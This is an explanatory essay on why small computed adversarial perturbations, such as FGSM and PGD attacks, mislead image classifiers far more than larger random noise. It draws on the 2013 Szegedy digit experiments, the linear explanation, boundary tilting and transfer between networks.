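# Why small adversarial perturbations defeat image classifiers that withstand much larger random noise

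## Images, decision boundaries and two kinds of disturbance

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or a thousand kinds of object. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, on labelled examples until the network labels most of the examples correctly. Trained networks also do well on new, ordinary pictures, but anyone who can run calculations on the network can find small changes to a picture's pixels that switch its label. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

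Random changes do much less harm than adversarial ones, even when they are far larger. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and about half still received the correct label. When they instead made a much smaller, computed change, the digits stayed readable but the attacked classifiers mislabelled every one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, still describe adversarial changes as fairly easy to compute but rarely found by chance unless they are large.

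### An image as a point in space

A digital image is a list of numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The length of the list is the image's dimension, d. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with one number per pixel, so d = 784. The small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. The standard input for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has d = 150,528.

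The d pixel values of an image fix a point in a space of d dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Every possible image of the same format is a point in this space, and most of them look like television static. A perturbation is a list of d changes, one for each pixel value. Adding it to an image gives the perturbed image, which is another point in the space.

A classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label. In the notation of Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, the classifier computes one score per class from the pixel values, and the label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the top two scores tie and the answer changes from one class to another. The distance to the boundary from an image x is the length of the shortest perturbation r that changes the answer:

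distance(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

The perturbation that achieves this minimum is the ideal adversarial perturbation. In practice, "adversarial perturbation" covers any perturbation computed from the classifier to change its answer with as little change to the image as possible.

A linear classifier has the simplest boundary. It multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. With two classes, its boundary is a hyperplane, the counterpart of a plane in d dimensions, and the distance from an image to the boundary is exactly the absolute value of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. A neural network's boundary can curve, but it is called flat near an image if it is close to a hyperplane there and the points on one side of it are misclassified.

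A classifier's error set is the set of all points it labels wrongly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this set to define both kinds of failure. A noisy image is an error if it lands in the set, and an adversarial example is a point in the set that lies close to a clean image. Both definitions rely on an assumption, which most of the field shares, that the correct label of an altered image is the label of the original. Nobody would dispute this for a faint perturbation, but under heavy noise a classifier can be scored as correct on a digit that a person could not have labelled with any confidence.

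### How large is a disturbance?

The L2 length of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Dividing it by √d gives the per-pixel size, or root mean square change per pixel, which Szegedy and colleagues report as "distortion". The maximum pixel change, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. These measures can rank the same perturbations quite differently, as some simple cases on an MNIST digit show.

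| Perturbation of a digit (d = 784) | L2 length | Per-pixel size | Maximum pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 0.036 | 1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.25 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | about 28 | about 1 | typically about 3.3 |

Gaussian noise is a perturbation whose values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Although each value is random, the length of the whole list varies little. The average square of a single value is σ², so the average squared length is d times σ², and the length should be close to σ√d. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves for σ = 1 that the average length lies within 1/√d of √d and that the variance of the length is at most 2 in any dimension. He also drew 100 random lists at each of several dimensions. The average length was 10.10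 at d = 100 and 1,000.03 at d = 1,000,000, with a variance of about a half in both cases.

For MNIST the conversion is easy because the square root of 784 is exactly 28. An adversarial perturbation with a per-pixel size of 0.063 has an L2 length of 0.063 × 28, or about 1.76. Noise with σ = 1 has a length of about 28, some sixteen times as much, and roughly 95 draws in 100 fall between 26.6 and 29.4. (These figures describe the noise as drawn. If software then clips every pixel back to the range from 0 to 1, the noise on a purely black-and-white digit shrinks to a length of about 14.)

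Almost all noisy versions of an image therefore lie in a thin shell around it. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.1, the shell has a radius of about 5.54. Drawing perturbations evenly from the whole ball inside such a shell rarely gives much shorter ones. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, compare a high-dimensional ball to an orange that is nearly all peel, because shrinking the radius by a fraction ε leaves only (1 − ε)^d of the volume. With d = 784 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.04 per cent, so a random point from the ball almost always lies in the outermost 1 per cent of its radius. In this dimension, noise at σ = 1 will in practice never produce a perturbation as short as 1.76. To match that length, the noise needs a σ of 0.063.

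### Finding an adversarial perturbation

Random noise can be made without any knowledge of the classifier, whereas an adversarial perturbation is usually made by adapting the method used to train the classifier. Training changes the classifier's weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the scores favour a wrong label and low when they favour the right one. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

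In both cases, a gradient guides the changes. For an attacker, the gradient is a list of d slopes, one per pixel value, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, so the attacker does not have to try the pixels one at a time. The slopes matter because perturbations of the same length can have very different effects on the loss, depending on their direction.

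Szegedy and colleagues set the task as a search for the shortest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving that exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weighting that just achieved the switch. It worked but was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

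perturbed image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

FGSM moves each pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The maximum pixel change is therefore ε, and the L2 length is ε√d, or slightly less if some slopes are exactly zero. On MNIST, ε = 0.25 gives an L2 length of 7, about four times the 1.76 of the earlier example. FGSM is fast but produces longer perturbations, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it should not be expected to find minimal ones.

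Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set of perturbations, the method moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. If the limit is on the maximum pixel change, for instance, it cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the result depends on the starting point by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The end points were far apart, in directions close to perpendicular to one another, so an image has many distinct adversarial perturbations that raise the loss by about the same amount.

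When a search finds a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, the boundary is no farther away than the size of that perturbation. A failed search proves very little, since a better one might succeed. Deciding exactly whether any perturbation within a given size crosses the boundary is NP-complete for common types of network, as Brau and colleagues recount, and no known method solves such problems efficiently at large sizes. Most published distances to the boundary are therefore upper estimates.

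### Average case and worst case

Random noise and adversarial search measure different properties of a classifier. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) distinguishes worst-case robustness, which is whether any perturbation within a given size changes the label, from average-case or "probabilistic" robustness, which depends on the share of random perturbations that change it. If 10 out of 1,000 random perturbations change the label, the classifier scores 99 per cent on the average-case measure but fails the worst-case one, because a single change is enough to fail it.

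The two measures are hard to compare because one is a percentage and the other a length. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) expresses both as lengths. It considers a sphere that grows around an image until more than a chosen small share of its surface would lie across the boundary. The sphere's final radius is the image's robustness to random noise. This can be compared directly with the distance to the boundary, which is the radius at which the sphere first touches the other side.

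Each measure also has a matching training method. Adversarial training computes new adversarial examples against the current network in each round and trains on them. Mądry and colleagues describe this as minimising the largest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause. Noise training adds random noise to the training images. Ford and colleagues, for example, drew a new σ for each image, between zero and a set maximum.

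### What "readable" means

There are three separate questions about how a person sees an adversarial image: whether they can name the object, whether they notice any change, and whether the perturbation means anything to them when viewed alone. Discussions of these images often confuse the first two, using "readable" and "imperceptible" as if they meant the same thing.

For the puzzle of the digits, the relevant question is whether people can still name the object. Heavy noise makes this difficult, but Goodfellow and colleagues remark that people have no difficulty reading digits perturbed by FGSM at ε = 0.25. Anyone would still notice the perturbation on a digit's plain background, because 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white.

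In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call a perturbation indistinguishable if a person cannot detect it even when comparing the image with the original, and content-preserving if the content survives, even if the change is obvious. Their example of a content-preserving perturbation is odd cropping in a pirated boxing broadcast, which viewers will tolerate if they can still follow the fight. Pixel measures are a poor guide to what people notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which neither L2 length nor maximum pixel change matched human judgements of a small change, and several more elaborate measures did no better. A disturbance with sixteen times the L2 length of another therefore need not look sixteen times as strong.

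Adversarial perturbations are hard to interpret when viewed apart from the image. For a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues could display the most damaging perturbation exactly, and a person would not readily connect it with either digit. The gradients that guide attacks on ordinary networks also look like noise to people, though *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features people recognise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) argues that some perturbations do contain recognisable shapes, obscured by noise and gaps. However, Gaussian noise viewed alone also means nothing to a person, so a perturbation that people can't interpret is not necessarily an effective one.

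## The 2013 comparison on handwritten digits

The main result of the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues is that a change too faint to see can make a deep network label a training image differently. Earlier attempts to explain why deep networks generalise had mostly dealt with distant points, such as a picture of a cup from an angle that appears nowhere in the training pictures, which may be far from all of them in pixel terms. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that these explanations took for granted that a network would keep the same label within some small radius of a training image, because such a faint change does not turn a cup into anything else. Kernel methods, an older family of techniques that label a new point largely by its similarity to the training points, depend on the same assumption.

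The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. A decade later, ICLR (2024) made it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award, and the programme chairs credited it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences. The comparison with random noise takes up only one figure and a few rows in two tables.

### The search for the nearest wrong label

In symbols, the search for the shortest perturbation r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label l is:

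minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

A label stays the same over wide stretches of image space and then switches all at once, so it gives a search no hint about which way to go. The loss for label l changes gradually, which is why the authors worked with a weighted sum of length and loss instead:

minimise c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

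The constant c sets the price of length. With a high c, the method returns a short perturbation that may leave the label unchanged. With a low c, it switches the label but uses a longer perturbation than necessary. A line search, which here means solving the problem repeatedly for different values of c, finds the value at which the label only just switches. (The paper asks for the smallest c that works. As the formula stands, the largest one gives the shortest perturbation, so this is probably a slip.)

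For each value of c, the 2013 paper used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also estimates how the slope is changing, using a short record of its recent steps, which lets it choose better directions. It does this without storing a full account of the curvature, which for one MNIST digit would take a table of 784 by 784 numbers. "Box-constrained" means that the pixel values must stay within set limits.

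The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where a search could get stuck. A neural network's loss is generally not convex, so the perturbations it found may be longer than the shortest possible ones, though probably not by much. DeepFool, a later attack, treats the boundary as flat near the current point, steps to the nearest part of it and repeats. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), DeepFool's perturbations were only slightly smaller than those from L-BFGS, although it ran more than thirty times faster.

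### Half the noisy digits, none of the adversarial ones

The first digit experiments used six small classifiers. Three were linear, two were networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and one applied a linear classifier to 400 features learned without labels. The two networks misclassified about 1.6 per cent of the test digits. The worst linear classifier misclassified 20 per cent because it was trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, to test whether it would still have adversarial examples. It did, but they required larger perturbations.

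The best-known result is a figure that sets adversarial digits beside noisy ones:

| Disturbance | Classifier | Per-pixel size | L2 length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | Linear | 0.06 | about 1.7 | 0% |
| Adversarial perturbation | Network with two layers of 200 units | 0.063 | about 1.8 | 0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | Not named | about 1 | about 28 as drawn | 51% |

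The search continues until the label changes, so a search that succeeds on every image always gives an accuracy of 0 per cent. The more informative result is therefore how small the perturbations were when accuracy reached zero. The 51 per cent accuracy under random noise does measure how well the classifier performed. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10 per cent, so much of what the classifier relied on had survived the noise.

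The statistician Cosma Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014 and put an exclamation mark after the 51 per cent. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014), he concluded that something about the structure of the perturbation must matter as well as its magnitude. His slides give the noise level as 0.1, a tenth of the true figure, so they understate the contrast.

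### Disturbances of equal size

The figure compares a faint perturbation with very heavy noise. The paper's tables contain a cleaner comparison, in which the two are about the same size. It uses three networks, A, B and C. A and B were trained on one half of the 60,000 MNIST training images, and C was trained on the other half. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The paper computes adversarial perturbations of the test digits for each network and tests all three networks on the perturbed digits. It then repeats the test with every perturbation enlarged to a per-pixel size of 0.1.

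| Disturbance of the test digits | Per-pixel size | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Adversarial for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
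| Adversarial for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Adversarial for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

At a size of 0.06, random noise added at most half a percentage point to the error rate, while a perturbation of the same size computed for the network made every answer wrong, so size cannot explain the difference. This comparison also avoids most of the problems with the famous figure, because the networks are identified, the noise is faint enough to leave the digits readable, and clipping the pixels could only reduce the noise below 0.06 without changing its order of magnitude.

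The six original classifiers showed a similar pattern on training images. In the two networks with hidden layers, noise with σ = 0.1 caused no errors, and noise with σ = 0.3, which has an L2 length of about 8.4, caused errors on roughly 5 per cent of the digits. The adversarial perturbations that made these networks misclassify every digit had lengths of only 1.6 to 1.8.

### Perturbations that work on other networks

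The off-diagonal figures in the table show how often perturbations computed for one network fool another, an effect researchers now call transfer. At size 0.1, perturbations made for A caused C to misread 43 per cent of the digits. If the harmful directions were accidents of a single training run, produced by the random starting weights or by quirks of the particular training images, these perturbations would be no worse for C than any others of their size, and C would misread about 2.7 per cent. The six transfer rates at that size ranged from 22 to 98 per cent.

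A and C had no training images in common, so their shared weakness must come from the general pattern of handwritten digits, the design of the networks or the way they were trained. Design alone does not account for it, because in the experiment with six classifiers, perturbations of size 0.1 computed for a linear classifier caused the network with 100-unit layers to misclassify 35.9 per cent of the digits. Noise of the same size had no effect on that network. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues called transfer "the most intriguing fact" about adversarial examples and used it to test their own explanation.

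Before they were enlarged, the perturbations transferred poorly, with five of the six rates below 10 per cent. This is to be expected, because the search stops as soon as an image crosses network A's boundary, and network C's boundary may not be in exactly the same place. Pushing the image further in the same direction takes it across C's boundary too, provided that the two networks are sensitive to similar directions.

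Large modern networks behave similarly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed perturbations for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and tried them on seven other ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Ten small FGSM steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6 per cent of the images but fooled the others on only 7.5 to 36.5 per cent. A single large step fooled ResNet-50 less than half the time, but it fooled each of the other seven more often than the ten small steps did. Evidently, a perturbation can fit one network too closely. A stronger attack designed for transfer fooled the other seven on 46.3 to 84.6 per cent of the images.

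How well a perturbation transfers also depends on the pair of networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer between ordinary classifiers under a plain PGD attack and stronger transfer among adversarially trained ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 architectures, found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those computed on ordinary networks. For deepfake detectors, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared underlying network mattered more for one attack and shared training data for another. A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the attacker computed the perturbation on a poorly matched network.

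One recent explanation for why networks share these directions is that they often have to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which is known as superposition. The features then cannot all be at right angles to one another, so activating one partly activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small artificial networks in which they could control this overlap and calculate the most damaging perturbation exactly. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.00 for random perturbations. As the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, transfer between them rose from 5 to 98 per cent.

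In that account, correlations in the inputs influence how a network packs its features together, so networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar overlaps. This would explain why A and C shared a weakness even though they had no training images in common. The exact calculations apply only to the artificial networks, but Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in image classifiers. They describe superposition as a sufficient cause of adversarial vulnerability, though not necessarily the only one.

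### How much weight the 51 per cent can bear

The 51 per cent figure is much less secure than the comparisons at equal size. One reason is that the authors call the noisy digits "hardly readable" in a caption but did not ask anyone to read them. *Single Pixel Image Classification using an Ultrafast Digital Light Projector* (2026) similarly calls MNIST digits under noise of σ = 1 "barely identifiable by a human observer" without testing this. In 2014 Shalizi suggested an experiment on people with adversarial images, and researchers later tested people on both adversarial and noisy images.

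The caption does not name the classifier that scored 51 per cent, and the paper does not describe what happened to pixels that the noise pushed outside the range from 0 to 1, a large share of them with σ = 1. If those pixels were clipped, the disturbance had a length of about 14, which is eight times that of the adversarial perturbation instead of sixteen. If they were not, the classifier received values such as −1.5 or 2.3, which a printed image cannot display, so the printed digits that readers find hard to make out are not exactly what the classifier received.

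The tested classifiers were also small, and none of the digit models was convolutional. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, were already the usual choice for vision. The paper does report attacks on AlexNet, a large convolutional network for ImageNet, using perturbations with an average per-pixel size of only about 0.0065 over 64 images. It does not report how random noise affected AlexNet.

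Later experiments on convolutional digit classifiers give very different figures for noise. Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020), in *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, trained one that classified 97.4 per cent of clean digits correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 18 per cent under noise with a variance of 0.05, or σ of about 0.22. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks with BANG*, tested another small convolutional network with heavier noise, with σ of about 0.39, which changed only about 20 per cent of its answers. They had selected digits that their networks classified correctly throughout training, which makes their result look somewhat better, but the gap is still wide. Networks with similar accuracy on clean digits can evidently differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate, so the figure of 51 per cent applies to one unnamed model and is not a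 general rate.

The asymmetry itself has better support. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested an ordinary convolutional network with 99.1 per cent accuracy. For each digit, they recorded the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that made the network misclassify it. The median was 1.1 when they used the best of many attacks on each digit and 5.2 for Gaussian noise. When they capped the length at 1.5, the network still classified 96 per cent of the digits correctly under noise but only 8 per cent under attack.

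This comparison is fairer than the one in the 2013 figure because both medians mark the point at which half the digits are misclassified. The gap is smaller, a factor of about five. The comparison still makes random noise look somewhat more effective than it typically is, because each noise length comes from the smallest successful noise for that digit, and a typical draw of the same length would do less damage.

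### The conjecture about pockets

Szegedy and colleagues saw a contradiction in their results. Their networks labelled about 98 per cent of new digits correctly, yet the researchers found a misclassified image very close to every digit they tried. If misclassified images are that close to every digit, one would expect ordinary test images to be misclassified more often.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" speculates that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of image space so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense, "much like the rational numbers", and so close to virtually every test image. There is a fraction between any two points on the number line, but a point chosen at random has zero probability of being one. If errors were arranged like this, random noise would miss them, while a directed search would always find one nearby. In the discussion at Carnegie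 Mellon, Martin Azizyan observed that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set without any effect on its average error. Shalizi agreed but suggested that proving such a set of adversarial images exists would be hard.

The analogy cannot be literally true. These classifiers compute their scores continuously, so a point that gets the wrong label by any margin has a small ball of other wrongly labelled points around it. Because that ball has volume, Gaussian noise has a nonzero chance of landing in it. A correctly labelled image likewise has a small ball around it that contains no errors, so the errors are not dense in the mathematical sense. The conjecture must mean, more loosely, that the error regions are tiny but scattered so widely that one lies near almost any image.

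Even in this form, the pocket explanation fits awkwardly with the paper's own tables. The attacked networks still got every digit wrong when the perturbations were enlarged by about two-thirds. If the pockets were small and isolated, the larger perturbations should have pushed at least some digits out the far side. Transfer between networks is also hard to explain if the pockets are scattered at random, because different networks would need to have them in similar places.

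Many vision researchers already added random distortions to their training images, but if the guess is right and errors sit in rare pockets, this is an inefficient way to find them. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" proposed feeding adversarial examples back into training, which should work better. Trained this way, a network with two layers of 100 units got below 1.2 per cent error on clean test digits, compared with 1.6 per cent when the only safeguard was a penalty on large weights. Shalizi was not sure that this got rid of the adversarial examples, since it might just move them elsewhere.

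He also offered a more ordinary explanation. A training set contains finitely many points with large gaps around each, and ordinary training rewards correct answers at those points. It doesn't reward stable labels in the gaps, so a network with errors there may be doing exactly what it was trained to do. Another member of the group, David Choi, wondered whether being close to a boundary might simply be normal in very high dimensions. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. Later researchers measured how much of the space around an image the errors fill and compared the results with what a flat boundary would produce.

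## The linear explanation, from 2014 to networks with random weights

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks respond to small changes in an almost linear way, and that a linear response to hundreds or thousands of pixels is enough to make computed changes far more damaging than random ones. This is close to the opposite of the pocket conjecture, according to which adversarial examples come from tiny error regions scattered through image space.

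### Adding up and cancelling out

Let w be the list of weights of a two-class linear classifier, so that its score for an image x is w·x and the sign of the score gives the answer. A perturbation η shifts the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving every pixel by exactly ε in the direction of the sign of its weight (or against it, to lower the score). Every pixel then contributes in the same direction:

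adversarial shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by ε. The contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size, the standard deviation, is

typical random shift = ε · √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) = ε‖w‖

Suppose a linear classifier for MNIST digits has 784 weights, each +0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.25. The adversarial and random perturbations both change every pixel by 0.25, up or down, so both have an L2 length of 7. The adversarial perturbation shifts the score by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. The weight vector w has length 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, so the random perturbation typically shifts the score by 0.25 × 2.8 = 0.7. The adversarial shift is 28 times as large, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of pixels.

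Random noise will almost never match the full adversarial shift. All 784 coins would have to land the right way, which has a probability of about 1 in 10²³⁶. Even half the shift would require at least 588 coins to land the right way, which happens less than once in 10⁴² tries.

Under a limit on the maximum pixel change, unequal weights narrow the gap. The ratio is about 22 if the weights follow a normal distribution, and it would be 1 if a single pixel carried all the weight. If the limit is on L2 length instead, an attacker can concentrate the change on the pixels with the largest weights, and the advantage over a random direction is √d whatever the weights are.

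Goodfellow and colleagues emphasised how small the change to each pixel can be. Image files often store only 256 levels per colour value, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to such a difference. But even when the maximum change per pixel is fixed, the sum of the effects grows with the number of pixels. They compared this to accidental steganography, the hiding of a message inside a picture, because the classifier responds to the faint signal that lines up with its weights rather than to much stronger ones that do not.

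### From a linear score to a one-step attack

FGSM follows from the same calculation with the loss in place of the score. Near an image x, the loss after a small perturbation η is approximately

loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + g·η

where g is the gradient at x. This has the form of a linear score with g as the weights, so the best choice under a limit of ε per pixel is η = ε · sign(g), which is FGSM. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability, the result is exact. One such classifier misread 1.6 per cent of 3s and 7s before the attack and 99 per cent after it, at ε = 0.25.

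For a neural network the formula is an approximation, and it can work well only if the slopes stay roughly the same between the original image and the perturbed one. The success of a single step is therefore evidence for the linear explanation. Under FGSM at ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 per cent of images. Its average confidence in its answers was 97.6 per cent. A convolutional maxout network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15 per cent of images at ε = 0.1.

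Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the maxout network's scores for a single image of a 4 as they varied ε along the FGSM direction. The scores formed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. A result from one digit is weak evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets, but it fits the 2013 finding that enlarged perturbations still fooled the attacked networks every time.

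On the linear view, adversarial examples also transfer between networks because networks trained on the same task end up with similar effective weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when the maxout network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure was 54.3 per cent for the maxout network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to images close to a stored template. The RBF network was also less vulnerable to FGSM, with 55.4 per cent errors and an average confidence of only 1.2 per cent when wrong. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions that resisted the attack ended in high error on the training set.

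### Training on noise as a control

If direction matters so much more than size, training on random noise should do little to protect a network from attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training maxout networks on digits with random noise added, limited to ε per pixel as in adversarial training, and then attacking the networks with FGSM.

| Training | Error rate under FGSM |
|---|---|
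| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Noise of +ε or −ε on every pixel | 86.2% |
| Noise drawn evenly between −ε and +ε | 90.4% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 17.9% |

Neither kind of noise made much difference. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the cancellation just described, in which the expected dot product between zero-mean noise and any fixed vector is zero. Many noisy digits are therefore no harder for the network than clean ones, and many are easier because the noise pushes the score the right way. In the worked example, a network trained on noise would see shifts of around 0.7 in training and then a shift of 19.6 under attack. They describe adversarial training as searching the possible noisy images for the few that are hard to classify and training on those.

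The control covers only small noise and a one-step attack, and later experiments with heavier noise found some benefit. The 17.9 per cent figure also overstates the network's robustness, since Mądry and colleagues showed that networks trained against one-step attacks remain vulnerable to attacks with many steps.

### Why should the boundary be close?

Cancellation explains the ratio between adversarial and random damage, but not how far away the boundary is. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made this their main objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that the shift w·η grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. The ratio of the two then stays constant, so a larger image need not be easier to attack.

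They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the dimension d by about 51. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes. Both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. The perturbations needed to make them misclassify 99 per cent of the digits had an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing these lengths by √d gives a per-pixel size of about 0.16 in each case, so the extra pixels had not made the classifier more fragile.

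Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image to the boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also place the resulting image between the two classes.

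This toy classifier is still far more sensitive to computed changes than to random ones. If the weights are 1, a computed change of 0.5 to each of the 5,000 pixels on the right shifts the score by 2,500, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by about 35. So linearity in a high dimension is enough to produce the asymmetry, but not enough to put the boundary close to the data.

They proposed a separate cause, boundary tilting, for the boundary's closeness to the images. Real images vary a great deal in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt steeply along a direction in which the images hardly vary without changing many labels, because few images lie between the original boundary and the tilted one. But the tilt brings the boundary much closer to the images.

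Their numerical example has two directions, with variances of 1 and one millionth. Increasing the boundary's tilt along the low-variance direction from 10 to 90 per cent of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of points. For a point one unit from the centre along the high-variance direction, the distance to the boundary falls from 0.99 to 0.16. Test accuracy would barely change, but an attacker would need less than a sixth of the original perturbation. In high dimensions, random noise would still rarely cross the tilted boundary, because a random perturbation is unlikely to point towards it, so the cancellation argument still holds.

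Tilting can result from overfitting, when a classifier uses directions of low variance to fit accidents of its training images. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, limits this. In Tanay and Griffin's account, a very strongly regularised linear SVM approaches the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer, and this minimises adversarial vulnerability. Similarly, in the 2013 results on linear classifiers, the one with the extreme weight penalty took the largest perturbations to fool but was much less accurate. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt, though its argument rests on interpretation rather than direct measurement of the boundary.

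Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues gave the best reply to the objection about dimension in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Programmers usually start a network with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√d, so that the signals inside the network keep the same scale however many inputs there are. The adversarial shift at a fixed ε therefore grows like d × 1/√d = √d, rather than like d as in the original argument. They proved that untrained networks follow this rule for almost all standard architectures.

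As d increases, the shift grows but the score of a network with random weights stays the same size. Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio requires weights that match the content of the image, so that the terms of w·x mostly add up. Random weights don't match the image, so the terms have mixed signs and cancel, much as they do for noise.

Whether the rule holds for a trained network depends on how well training has aligned the weights with the images. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the dependence on dimension persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened with stronger regularisation and eventually disappeared. This may reconcile their results with those of Tanay and Griffin, who regularised the SVMs in their enlargement test quite strongly and noted that lighter regularisation would have given fewer errors. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found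 that gradients differed markedly between training and test images, and therefore suggested that networks may behave more like untrained ones away from their training data.

### Networks that nobody has trained

If random weights are enough for adversarial perturbations to exist, untrained networks should have them too. Accuracy is not meaningful for an untrained network, so the only question is how small a perturbation can change its classification.

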